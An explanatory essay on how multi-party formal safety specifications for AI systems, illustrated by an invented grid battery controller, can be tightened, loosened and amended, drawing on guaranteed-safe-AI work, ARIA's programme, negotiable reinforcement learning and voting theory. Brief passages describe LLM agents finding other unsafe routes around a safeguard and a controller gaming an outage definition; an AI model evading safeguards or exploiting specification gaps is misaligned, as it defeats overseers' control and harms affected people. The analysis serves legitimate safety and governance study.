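# Renegotiating and amending agreed AI safety specifications over time

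## What an agreed safety specification is and why it has to change

An AI safety specification is a statement of which behaviours of an AI system, or which probabilities of harm, are acceptable. It is formal, meaning that a computer can check a system against it, which is impossible with a sentence like "the system must not be dangerous". One developer can write a specification alone, but a system that runs a power grid affects many people with their own views of what is acceptable, so its specification may depend on the consent of several persons, firms, states or groups.

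A specification of that kind is harder to change. An amendment is a change made under a procedure the parties set for changing it. Renegotiation is bargaining over the terms again, whether or not the agreement provides for it. After either one, someone has to show that the running system meets the new terms.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of the AI system's surroundings and how the system affects them. The specification defines, in the world model's terms, which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, meets the specification in the world model.

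The verifier produces a certificate, which is evidence that other people can check. The strongest certificate is a proof that the policy never breaks the specification. Weaker certificates include a sound upper bound on the probability of a breach and, weaker still, an estimate of such a bound that converges as the computer does more work. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. This is important when the parties distrust each other, because each can run its own checker without having to understand the AI system.

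A verifier needs a world model to check a system's effects on the world. Without one, it can only check how the system's outputs relate to its inputs. For a battery controller, that would leave out what a city's residents care about, which is whether the lights stay on. But a guarantee that uses a world model holds only relative to that model and the specification.

### The grid example

In a hypothetical agreement, an AI controller charges and discharges batteries on a regional power grid. The grid operator, the city and the battery owners have all consented to its specification, which limits the probability of a long outage to 1 in 1,000 a year and battery temperatures to 45 °C. The controller has a certificate that it meets both limits. The certificate also proves that the probability of a long outage is at most 0.4 in 1,000 a year, which is stricter than the parties required.

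The certified outage bound of 0.4 in 1,000 holds only in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to calculate how much model error can weaken such a guarantee. If the model goes wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With one step a day and $\varepsilon$ at 1 in 100,000, the chance that the model fails at some point in a year is up to about 3.6 in 1,000, and the certificate covers nothing that happens after such a failure. Adding the certified 0.4 gives an outage bound of about 4 in 1,000, four times the agreed limit, even though the controller's proof is correct. The true probability may be far lower, but that has not been proved.

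### What agreement adds

The three-part scheme does not require several parties, so a specification that one firm drew up in private could qualify. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the specification encode society's criteria for risk, but they say only that collective deliberation should "ideally" determine those criteria.

The numbers in an agreed specification reflect negotiation as well as engineering. The 45 °C limit is based partly on facts about batteries and partly on a compromise between the owners, who wanted the batteries kept cool so they would last, and the operator, who wanted to run them hard. If an engineer shows that 47 °C is just as safe, that doesn't show that the owners should accept it. They may have made a concession to get the 45 °C limit, and they can reasonably ask what they will get for giving it up.

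Certificates also let parties check one another's compliance with very little trust. Dalrymple and colleagues credit this kind of mutual checking with much of the success in ratifying several nuclear treaties.

Recent theory addresses how parties might reach an initial agreement. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) assumes that each stakeholder has a private minimum standard and answers only yes or no to a proposed deployment. Proposals may be mixtures, such as sending 90% of traffic to a strong but risky model and 10% to a robust fallback. In one example with three stakeholders and three options, each option alone fails at least one stakeholder's standard, but a mixture of 25%, 60% and 15% satisfies everyone. The paper's algorithms either find a mixture that everyone accepts or certify that none exists. If none exists, the stakeholders need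 better options, because further searching for a compromise among the current ones cannot succeed.

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) do not require unanimity. They ask which options a society should consent to, and one of their examples is the set of dispatch actions that an autonomous energy grid may take without human approval. They recognise three grounds for refusing an option: too few people approve of it, it comes at a disproportionate cost to a minority, or a clearly superior option exists. Both models take the people and their attitudes as given, so they apply directly to making an agreement but only indirectly to changing one.

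### Where the work stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supports the work behind both papers through Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme. The programme set out to build "gatekeepers", which combine a world model and a specification with machine learning to keep other AI agents' behaviour safe. *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA's call for proposals from October of that year, offered £3.4m to teams from economics, law and the social and political sciences. ARIA wanted tools to help stakeholders deliberate over specifications and acceptable risks, and "quantitative bargaining solutions" for differences that deliberation cannot resolve. It also wanted ways to elicit societal risk curves, which plot the frequency of accidents against the number of deaths they cause and are already common in nuclear energy and aviation. In the long term, it envisioned a platform where many actors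 could verify that AI systems comply with internationally agreed norms.

ARIA chose six teams. The projects listed on its *Safeguarded AI* page include one on aggregating safety preferences, led by Dong's co-author Markus Brill, and one on deliberative AI specifications, led by Aviv Ovadya.

The programme then changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview from November 2025, David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected. ARIA dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine learning team, since Dalrymple expected many of the abilities in question to arrive soon anyway, and expanded its work on mathematical tools. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann, by then the director, reports that the £18m meant for machine learning has gone to tooling. She also judges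 that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, and turns the programme towards societal resilience.

The thesis's aims still include preference aggregation and workflows in which people and AI systems update specifications and guarantees as they learn more. These workflows are about the closest the thesis comes to discussing amendment. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme ends in late 2027. As of December 2026, the open call on its page is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs.

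This is a mixed result for agreed specifications. If AI systems get good at formal proof, checking a system against new terms should take less work. Getting the parties to agree on those terms is a separate problem, and ARIA has scaled back the goal that depended on solving it.

ARIA's documents describe no specification in use that several parties agreed and that a formal method enforces. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of agents built on large language models and finds no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for a whole task, whoever wrote the specification. Runtime monitoring is the most mature method, and its guarantees cover single steps or short horizons. The review also reports a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which a safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions. The agents found other unsafe routes, and in most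 settings they completed fewer than one task in twenty correctly and without a breach.

The review excludes systems without a language model, so it may not cover a controller like the one in the grid example. The closest real project to that example is the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, part of ARIA's programme, which develops safeguarded AI for devices at the edge of the grid. Its team says that the lack of safety guarantees has so far kept industry from adopting such AI methods. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) says of AI systems more generally that many ignore democratic input or offer no way to give it.

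A working arrangement may exist that none of these works covers. But without an example to study, claims about how agreed specifications fare over time have to rest on theory and experience with other kinds of agreement.

### Tightening, loosening and doing both

Any specification $S$ permits some set of behaviours, $P(S)$. A change from $S$ to $S'$ is a tightening if it only removes behaviours from this set, a loosening if it only adds them, and a mixed change if it does both. "Behaviour" has to cover the system's whole conduct, including the probability of each outcome, because a single bad year neither meets nor breaks a limit of 1 in 1,000 per year.

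In the grid example, lowering the outage limit to 0.5 in 1,000 tightens the specification, and raising the temperature limit to 47 °C loosens it. A deal that does both is a mixed change. Mixed changes are probably the usual outcome of bargaining, because each side wants something in return for what it gives up. They can also happen by accident. For example, replacing "never above 45 °C" with "no more than 40 °C on average" sounds stricter, but it allows a short period at 50 °C.

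If the world model stays the same, a certificate that a controller meets the specification still holds after the specification is loosened, but may not hold after it is tightened. A new world model does not change which behaviours the specification permits, but it can change which policies are judged to produce them. A controller can therefore lose its certificate even if the specification stays the same.

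### Five reasons for change

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety they would give. The highest-ranked one "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts", so perhaps nobody would ever need to amend it. Every specification below it is a partial statement that particular people wrote at a particular time, and it can need amending for five reasons: new hazards, changed circumstances, changed values, a changed population, and mistakes that were there from the start. A permanent agreement would have to anticipate all of the hazards and changes and contain no mistakes.

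The clearest reason to change a specification is the discovery of a new hazard. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that a specification can work in the situations where developers train and test a system but reward unacceptable behaviour in new ones. Suppose engineers on the invented grid learn that one make of battery cell can catch fire at 43 °C. A controller that holds those cells at 44 °C still complies with the specification, and its certificate is still valid. No alarm goes off because the world model doesn't include fires.

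Circumstances can also change without a new danger appearing. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they get used to them, which would invalidate a safety assessment based on earlier traffic. They think developers should assume that conditions will shift, partly because powerful AI systems will create unfamiliar situations. On the grid, the change might be hotter summers or a rapid increase in electric cars. The world model needs correcting first, and often that will be enough. The specification needs reconsidering if the corrected model shows that no available controller can keep long outages below 1 in 1,000, or that a much stricter limit could now be met with almost no sacrifice.

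What people are willing to accept also changes, and the system itself can be a cause. Choo and colleagues observe that stakeholders commonly judge a proposal against a reference point, such as the system already in production. If so, a good system raises the standard its successors are judged by. The city agreed to 1 in 1,000 and has been getting 0.4 in 1,000 or better. After some years, its residents may feel entitled to the better figure, while the operator regards the gap as spare capacity.

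The set of parties whose acceptance counts can also change. If everyone must agree, as in Choo and colleagues' model, a new party can shrink the set of acceptable deployments, or even empty it, but never enlarge it. Under weaker rules, newcomers reduce the influence of existing parties. One rule that Dong and colleagues propose lets a group block an option if all its members disapprove of it and all rank a large enough share of the other options above it. A group of 30 voters out of 100 must rank more than 70% of the other options above it. If 50 more people join, the same 30 voters must rank more than 80% above it. Battery owners in that position would lose some protection without anyone having proposed it.

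Finally, the original specification may have been wrong. Parties bargain in ordinary language, and someone then has to translate the result into logic. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues report, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. Newer models may well do better, and careful parties would have people check the result. But the verifier cannot catch a mistranslation, because it works from the translation and will correctly certify whatever that says. Ammann similarly argues that as proofs become easy to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions behind them.

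A faithful translation can still be a poor measure of what the parties cared about. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Suppose the parties on the grid defined a long outage as one of more than four hours. A controller meant to limit battery wear could then repeatedly leave a district dark for three hours and fifty minutes and stay within the specification. The battery owners may want something in return for closing that gap, even though the change seems minor, because it has made their cells last longer.

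## Writing foreseeable changes into the agreement

Parties can foresee some changes well enough to agree in advance how to respond. On the invented grid, the parties know that batteries age and that summers may get hotter, though not how soon. For each change, they can set a term that applies whatever happens, write a term that depends on a future event, or leave the term open to negotiate later.

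A fixed term like the 45 °C limit is the easiest to prove and to check, and nobody can dispute whether it applies, but it stays in force after the reasons for it have gone. An event-dependent term might lower the limit to 42 °C after three overheating warnings in a row. The verifier can check the controller against both limits, and against the switch between them, before the controller runs, so the change needs no vote or new proof when the warnings come. But the parties have to describe the event precisely enough for a computer to detect it, and trust the sensor.

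An open term spares them that work and lets them decide once they know the facts. But by then one of them may badly need the other's consent, and fear of ending up in that position can deter it from investing. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Investors already use contract terms that depend on later events. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) describes Kaplan and Strömberg's study of venture capital deals. In these deals, the investor may gain control of a start-up's board if earnings or net worth fall below a stated level, and it gives up most of its control rights if the firm does very well. Both sides can verify whether these conditions have been met.

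### Why no contract lists every event

Hart's main example is a power plant that is built next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities and the contract can't specify them all. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, and the contract may allow the mine to supply coal full of it. For Hart, the critical question about an incomplete contract is who has the right to decide on the things it leaves out.

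Other economists doubt that leaving events out of a contract has to do much harm. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that parties who cannot describe future events can still reach an optimal contract if they can assign probabilities to their possible gains and losses. On this view, the battery owners need only a rough probability of losing a given sum from any cause, as an insurer might have, even if they never imagined a fire in one make of cell. The result depends on technical conditions, which Maskin and Tirole say most models in the field satisfy, and they give examples where it fails.

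In the model in *Unforeseen Contingencies* (Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli, 2002), the parties can calculate their expected payoffs, but the best terms vary with circumstances so intricately that no finite description comes close to capturing them.

A formal specification is probably more exposed to this problem than an ordinary contract, because a court can decide afterwards whether a strange case counts as "overheating", while a verifier needs a definition beforehand, in the terms of the world model. Event-dependent terms therefore suit things the parties already know how to measure, such as temperature or demand, and the parties need an amendment procedure for everything else.

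### The bet inside an efficient agreement

When parties disagree about how likely an event is, they can all expect to do better under terms that depend on it. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

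The general result concerns Pareto-optimal policies, meaning those that nobody can improve for one party without making them worse for another. Party $i$ has a utility function $U_i$ and its own probabilities $P_i$. Since the parties can also choose between policies at random, any Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of expected utilities, for some weights $w_i$ that the parties settle at the start:

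$$\sum_i w_i\,E_i[U_i]$$

Each expectation is an average over the records of observations $o$ that the controller might have collected by a given date. Splitting it up accordingly gives

$$\sum_o \sum_i w_i\,P_i(o)\,E_i[U_i \mid o]$$

The controller's actions after a given record affect only the terms for that record, so the best policy maximises the inner sum separately for each $o$. In that sum, party $i$'s effective weight is $w_i P_i(o)$. (Strictly, $P_i(o)$ is the probability of the observations given the actions the controller has already taken.) A party gains influence to the extent that its beliefs predicted what happened. Critch (2017) had derived the same rule a few months earlier in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*.

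Suppose the city and the battery owners use such weights to choose among the policies that the specification permits. The city mostly wants stored energy ready for outages, and the owners mostly want their batteries to last. They start with equal weights. The city thinks there is an 80% chance that a sensor will issue an overheating warning in any given month, while the owners think the chance is 20%. Both treat the months as independent. After three months, the situation is as follows.

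| Warnings in three months | City's probability | Owners' probability | Effective weights, city to owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.2% | 0.8% | 64 to 1 |
| 2 | 38.4% | 9.6% | 4 to 1 |
| 1 | 9.6% | 38.4% | 1 to 4 |
| 0 | 0.8% | 51.2% | 1 to 64 |

The owners accepted this because they believed they had an 89.6% chance of coming out ahead, and the city believed the same about itself. After three warnings, the controller started running the batteries almost entirely for the city's benefit. The weights don't depend on what the warnings mean for the batteries, which makes this a strange response to overheating. Flips of a coin that the parties believed to be biased in opposite directions would shift the weights in the same way.

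The owners are complaining even though what they want has not changed. They always wanted more in the case of three warnings, but they gave it up in exchange for more in the quiet cases. Those cases can no longer happen, so the owners have nothing left to gain from the exchange and a strong reason to ask for new terms.

The figure of 64 to 1 also assumes that the owners don't revise their estimate after each warning. Parties who revise their estimates as evidence comes in lose less weight when their first estimate is wrong. If each warning had raised the owners' estimate for the next month, from 20% to 33% and then to 43%, they would have given the run of three a probability of 2.9%, and the weights would stand at about 18 to 1.

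If the city and the owners share the same beliefs, $P_i(o)$ is the same for both after every record. It then multiplies the whole sum, so it doesn't affect which policy is best, and the weights stay where they started. In this case, Critch and Russell's result reduces to an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which recommends fixed weights.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent that follows the rule as it moves around a grid with two goals, one for each party. The first party believes that every move works as intended, and the second believes that moves fail 20% of the time. In a world where moves always worked, the agent first headed for the second party's goal. After eight successful moves, which the second party would have thought only 17% likely, it turned round and went to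 the first party's goal. In a world where moves could fail, the first one did. The first party had considered that impossible, so its weight fell to zero, and no later observation could have raised it.

Desai and colleagues then used simulation to estimate how much reward the losing party would expect at each point. The second party's expected reward fell sharply once the agent turned, and the first party's fell immediately. The researchers warn that a party in this position "may be tempted to end cooperation". The experiment did not let the parties leave, so it shows when the temptation would arise but not whether anyone would act on it.

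### Groups that disagree about time

A plan is dynamically consistent if the people who judged it best at the start still judge it best when the time comes to carry it out. A group's plan can fail to be consistent simply because some members are more patient than others, even when everyone agrees on the facts and nothing unexpected happens.

Suppose two parties have equal weight, and each year of delay multiplies a benefit's value by 0.9 for one and by 0.5 for the other. They can have a small battery upgrade now, worth 10 to each of them, or a better one in a year, worth 14 to each when it arrives. Their combined value is 10 + 10 = 20 for the upgrade now and 14 × (0.9 + 0.5) = 19.6 for the later one, so the group takes the smaller upgrade. If both options are a year further off, the combined values are 10 × (0.9 + 0.5) = 14 and 14 × (0.81 + 0.25) = 14.84, so the group plans to wait for the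 better upgrade. After a year, it faces the first choice again and abandons its plan. Each party alone would have been consistent, because the patient one would choose the better upgrade both times and the impatient one would choose the smaller.

In *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011, final version 2015), Jackson and Yariv prove that this problem is general. If members discount the future at different rates, any way of combining their preferences that respects unanimity and does not simply follow one member must be time-inconsistent. They also had laboratory subjects choose on behalf of such groups. Three quarters of the subjects favoured the present, as in the upgrade example, and fewer than 2% were consistent.

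Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that the theorem tacitly assumes that the group weighs its members in the same way at every date. The group can be consistent if it instead multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor every year. In the upgrade example, the weights after one year are then 0.9 and 0.5. The group compares 10 × 1.4 with 14 × 1.06, just as it did when it made the plan, and it waits. They also point out that the laboratory subjects made one-off choices and could not overturn an earlier plan, so the experiment did not test this kind of consistency.

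That reasoning is correct, but a group that sticks to its plans has to give the more patient party more and more weight. If two parties start with equal weight and have yearly discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, after ten years the patient one has $(0.9/0.5)^{10}$, or about 357, times the weight of the other. An agreement can either keep the weights fixed and have the group abandon its plans, or keep the plans and let one party lose almost all its influence. Differences in belief lead to the same choice, but nobody knows beforehand which party will lose influence.

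### Committing, capping and agreeing on the evidence

The parties could commit to the original plan and ignore later complaints. This preserves each party's full expected gain, and the controller can apply the agreed weights automatically. But proving that the controller follows the weights does not show that the owners will leave their batteries connected. Critch and Russell attach the condition that the parties must remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets have been settled.

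A further objection applies over long periods. Pitis (2023) makes it about discounting in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. A perfectly consistent plan lets the preferences of the first period decide everything afterwards, and people whose preferences have changed "should not be stuck implementing the preferences of our ancestors".

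A second possibility is to limit how far the weights may move. How much this reduces the expected gain depends on where the limit is set. In the cake example, the robot gives someone the whole cake only if that person has more than twice the other's weight. A cap of 3 to 1 would preserve the full expected gain, although the uncapped weights reach 9 to 1. A cap of 1.5 to 1 would eliminate the bet and return both parties to 20. Most real decisions respond more gradually to the weights, so a cap would usually reduce the expected gain somewhat, but the example suggests that extreme weights may add little. On the grid, a cap of 4 to 1 would leave the owners with a fifth of the total weight after three warnings instead of a sixty-fifth.

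Pitis proposes a softer limit for differences in patience, called historical discounting. At every step, the rule mixes the weights inherited from the past with those the parties would choose today, and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets the share of the past. Pitis tests it on an agent that divides its time between work and play and whose preferences gradually change. With $\eta = 1$, the agent follows its first plan, which is to play once and then work forever, for a value of 3.200 by the standards of the first day. With $\eta = 0.9$, it works for only 14 steps before adapting to its new preferences, and the value by the same standards is 3.105. The first decision-maker therefore keeps 97% of the value while giving up control of the distant future. This is one invented example, and Pitis did not try the rule on differences in belief, but it is a good argument against treating commitment as all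 or nothing.

The last option, agreeing on the evidence before agreeing on the terms, is the best of the three for differences in belief. In the cake bet, Alice and Bob each expect 27, for a total of 54, but whatever the colour, one of them will get 30 and the other nothing. Splitting the cake would have given them 40 between them. They both prefer the bet only because at least one of them is wrong, which philosophers and economists call spurious unanimity.

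Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, turn this into a test. A change passes if every affected party prefers it and there is at least one belief they could all share under which they would all still prefer it. The cake bet fails because Alice would gain only if red were more than two thirds likely, and Bob only if it were less than one third likely. Disagreement alone doesn't make a deal fail. In one of their examples, a start-up's founder thinks it 90% likely to succeed and an investor thinks it 30% likely, but their deal passes because both would still want it if they shared the founder's estimate.

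The test helps sort terms that depend on events. A term that lowers the temperature limit after three warnings can pass, because under some plausible beliefs about what the warnings mean, both the city and the owners would want a cooler battery. A term that only transfers a benefit from the owners to the city after three warnings, and back again after three quiet months, cannot pass. Parties who apply the test would include terms that respond to danger and leave out terms that only reward whichever party forecasts better.

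They may also disagree less than two people waiting for a cake. The verifier already needs a world model that they all accept, and if they also use its probabilities to set the weights, the weights stay fixed. Pitis similarly argues that, under the scheme of Desai and colleagues, an AI system with better information than the parties leaves them worse off than they could be if it follows each party's own beliefs, so they should try to agree on probabilities first.

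The parties often won't fully agree on the evidence. Gilboa and colleagues accept that nobody has a scientific way to measure the probability of events like wars. Agreeing on a range of probabilities doesn't solve the problem. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that even people who share the same set of candidate probabilities can face a conflict between a form of the unanimity principle and respect for everyone's tastes. Evidence can't settle disagreements about discounting either, because impatience isn't a mistake about the facts. Pitis raises the possibility of an objective rate of time preference but leaves it open. The parties should probably agree on what evidence they can, keep bets out of the terms, and cap any remaining movement in the weights.

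### Regret or a moral claim

Suppose the grid agreement did contain the bet, the three warnings have come, and the owners ask for equal weights again. If their only argument is that the warnings were unlikely, they are regretting a lost bet. They thought it more likely than not that three quiet months would give them the same 64-to-1 advantage. The city can fairly ask whether they would have agreed to return to equal weights in that case.

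The fact that the bet was a bad idea doesn't help the owners much. The argument about spurious unanimity is a reason not to write such a term, but once the result is known, cancelling the term helps only the loser. If parties expected losers to be let off, they could bet without risking a loss.

The same goes for someone who loses influence through impatience. Millner and Heal imagine twins who share an inheritance equally. Ada spends most of hers in ten years while Bertha saves. A planner who looks only at the present then takes some of Bertha's savings to make them equal again. They suggest that most people would find this unfair to Bertha. That judgement depends on Ada having benefited from her early spending, so it would not apply to someone who inherited Ada's position without that benefit.

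The owners would have a moral claim if the bet had been unfair. The derivation assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and understand the policy they are choosing. If the city had withheld records showing that warnings were common, or could influence how often the sensor went off, the owners would not have knowingly accepted the risk they lost on. They would also have a claim if the new weights put people in danger. One way to tell such a claim from regret is to ask whether it would still stand if the owners had won. A risk of fire, for example, would be just as good a reason to change the terms after three quiet months.

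## Choosing who can amend what, and by what majority

The battery owners' complaint may be regret or a moral claim, but either way someone has to decide whether to change the terms. Suppose nine delegates make that decision for the invented grid, three each from the operator, the city and the owners. If an amendment needs only five votes, the operator and the city can raise the temperature limit over the owners' objections. If it needs all nine, one delegate can block a change that everyone else wants.

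*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) describes the choice of a voting threshold as a trade-off between two costs. External costs are what a person expects to lose from other people's decisions against their interests. These costs fall as the required number of votes rises, and they reach zero at unanimity because anyone can block a harmful decision. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the required number of votes, very steeply near unanimity, because each voter can hold out for most of the gain when every vote is needed. Under a lower threshold, a proposal's supporters can respond to an unreasonable demand by turning to another voter. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs.

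Buchanan and Tullock see nothing special about a simple majority, since the total could be lowest at almost any number of votes. They also assume that voters can't predict which side they will be on in later decisions, and therefore want a rule that works well on average. That is only partly true on the grid. The owners already know they will usually want cooler batteries, so they have good reason to insist on at least seven votes, because the other two parties have six between them.

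### When voters make mistakes

A vote can also go wrong without any conflict of interest. Suppose all nine delegates want the same thing, and each judges an amendment correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The probability that a good amendment gets at least $k$ votes is

$$\sum_{j=k}^{9}\binom{9}{j}\,0.8^{j}\,0.2^{9-j}$$

Swapping 0.8 and 0.2 gives the probability that a bad amendment passes. With a threshold of five votes, good amendments pass 98.0% of the time and bad ones 2.0%. With seven, the figures are 73.8% and 0.03%, and with nine, 13.4% and 0.00005%.

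The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to pass a bad amendment than to lose a good one. Raising the threshold from $k$ votes to $k+1$ changes the result only when exactly $k$ delegates are in favour, which is $4^{2k-9}$ times as likely for a good amendment as for a bad one. If good and bad proposals are equally common, going from five votes to six is worthwhile only if passing a bad amendment does more than 4 times as much harm as losing a good one. Going from six to seven requires more than 64 times as much harm, and going from eight to nine requires more than 16,384 times as much. Seven votes might be reasonable for a change that could cause fires, but nine is hard to justify on these grounds, especially since a good amendment may itself prevent a fire.

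All of this assumes that delegates make errors independently, but real delegates talk to each other and read the same reports. The table compares independent voting with two kinds of correlated voting, with each delegate still right 80% of the time. In one, each party's three delegates always vote together, but the parties judge independently. In the other, all nine delegates follow a single engineering report.

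| Votes needed | Independent delegates: good / bad pass | Parties vote as blocs: good / bad pass | Everyone follows one report: good / bad pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.0% / 2.0% | 89.6% / 10.4% | 80% / 20% |
| 7 | 73.8% / 0.03% | 51.2% / 0.8% | 80% / 20% |
| 9 | 13.4% / 0.00005% | 51.2% / 0.8% | 80% / 20% |

If every delegate follows the same report, and that report is right 80% of the time, a fifth of bad amendments will pass whatever the threshold, even if the vote must be unanimous. This is a risk for parties to a formal specification because they share a world model. If the model doesn't include fires, all nine delegates may approve a limit of 47 °C in good faith. A second report from engineers who use a different model would help more than a higher threshold. If an amendment needed favourable reports from two independent and equally accurate sources, bad amendments would pass 4%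 of the time and good ones 64%.

### Voting on the voting rule

The delegates may also want to change the threshold itself. Until 2000, school bonds in California needed two thirds of the vote, but voters could change that requirement by a simple majority. That year, 53.4% voted to lower it to 55%. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) use this as an example of an inherently unstable arrangement. On the grid, a seven-vote threshold for raising the temperature limit would offer little protection if five delegates could lower the threshold to five and then raise the limit.

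Barbera and Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if the group, voting under that rule, would not replace it with another. A threshold of $s$ votes is self-stable if no other threshold has the support of $s$ or more voters. In their model, voters don't know what future proposals will be, only how likely each voter is to favour a change. Voters who are more likely to favour change want a lower threshold.

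Some groups have no self-stable threshold. In one of their examples, three voters each have a 1 in 2 chance of favouring a change, a fourth has a 3 in 8 chance and a fifth has a 3 in 16 chance. The first three would like a threshold of two votes, the fourth would like three and the fifth would like four. If the threshold is three, the first three voters lower it to two. Two votes are then enough to change it again, so the fourth and fifth voters raise it back to three. Thresholds of one, four and five don't last either.

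A separate, higher threshold for changing the rule stops this. If changing the threshold takes four votes, a threshold of three survives, because only three voters want to lower it and only one wants to raise it. Barbera and Jackson prove that majority rule for ordinary decisions, with unanimity required to change the rule, is stable in every group. Requiring two thirds to change the rule isn't always enough. In another of their examples, 11 of 16 voters almost always favour change and the other five almost never do. The 11 want to lower the threshold below a majority, and they can, because they make up more than two thirds of the group.

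The two economists don't claim that stable rules are better. A bad rule can survive because too few people can change it, and unanimity gets harder to reach as a group grows.

### A rule that amends itself

Suppose the grid agreement's rule is that an amendment is valid if and only if seven delegates approve it, and seven delegates vote to change "seven" to "nine". The new rule gets its authority from the old one but contradicts it, since seven votes are enough only under the old rule. The Danish jurist and logician Alf Ross argued that no valid inference leads from consistent premises to a conclusion that contradicts them. If so, the highest amendment rule in a legal system cannot authorise its own replacement.

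*The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law* (Suber, 1990) explains Ross's answer to the obvious objection that the old and new rules are never in force at the same time. Separating them in time prevents two conflicting laws from being valid together, but the inference still goes from one rule to its contradiction.

Suber accepts the logical point but rejects the legal conclusion. By his count, self-amendment has happened in 47 of the 50 US states, and lawyers don't find it controversial. Without it, nobody could ever lawfully change the amendment rule, and Suber thinks law can tolerate a paradox much more easily than an unchangeable rule.

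Contradictory amendment rules are a bigger problem for a verifier than for a court, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. A verifier that took both rules as assumptions could certify any change. The parties can avoid this by numbering the versions, since "amending version 1 takes seven votes" and "amending version 2 takes nine votes" don't contradict each other. Another rule then has to determine which version is in force, presumably the latest one passed under the previous version's procedure. The parties can't amend that rule from within the system, and anyone who steals the keys to the software that applies it can bypass all the other rules.

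Suber also discusses rules that forbid their own amendment. Courts typically approve changes to such rules anyway, but software that enforces one will reject every change, and the parties may have to replace the whole controller to remove the rule. An unamendable clause is therefore much riskier in a formal specification than in a constitution.

Seven delegates also shouldn't be able to impose a nine-vote rule, because they could use a temporary advantage to make their decisions almost permanent. A simple safeguard is to require the higher of the old and new thresholds, so that raising the threshold from seven votes to nine takes nine votes.

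### Sorting changes into tiers

Buchanan and Tullock argue that a group should use different voting thresholds for different kinds of decision. People will want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their established rights, and will accept a lower threshold where the possible damage is smaller. In one of their examples, a zoning board may need near-consensus among the neighbouring owners to change the permitted use of a plot of land.

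The grid agreement might divide changes into four tiers:

| What changes | Example | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limits | The 45 °C limit, within an agreed range of 43 to 46 °C | A technical committee decides, unless a party objects |
| Definitions | A "long outage" lasts more than four hours | Seven votes |
| Aims | Protect the city from outages without wearing out the batteries | Eight votes |
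| The amendment rule | The thresholds in this table | Nine votes |

The agreed range stops the committee from undoing the owners' deal. The owners may not mind a change of one degree, but they would object to 50 °C.

Definitions cause more trouble because they can look technical when they aren't. If the parties redefine a long outage as one of more than six hours, the limit of 1 in 1,000 a year stays the same, but it no longer restricts how often the controller can leave a district without power for five hours. The tier should therefore depend on what a change does, not where it appears in the specification. A verifier can help if it can compare the behaviours that the old and new specifications permit. A new definition that leaves them unchanged is only a clarification. For other changes, the parties may want a higher voting threshold for loosening the specification than for tightening it.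 They also need to decide who assigns each change to a tier, because a committee that classifies its own proposals will be tempted to call them all technical.

### A draft treaty with two routes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with tiers of this kind. The treaty would halt the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Countries would have to ban AI training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and monitor those above $10^{22}$. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work.

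Under Article XIV, the technical body may change definitions and methods of implementation, but any Council member can veto the change. A fundamental revision of an article's purpose, or of how the coalition governs itself, is an amendment and takes effect when the Council reaches consensus. Other countries may recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. Under Article III, if waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the computing thresholds, the boundaries of restricted research, or the size of chip cluster that countries must monitor. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

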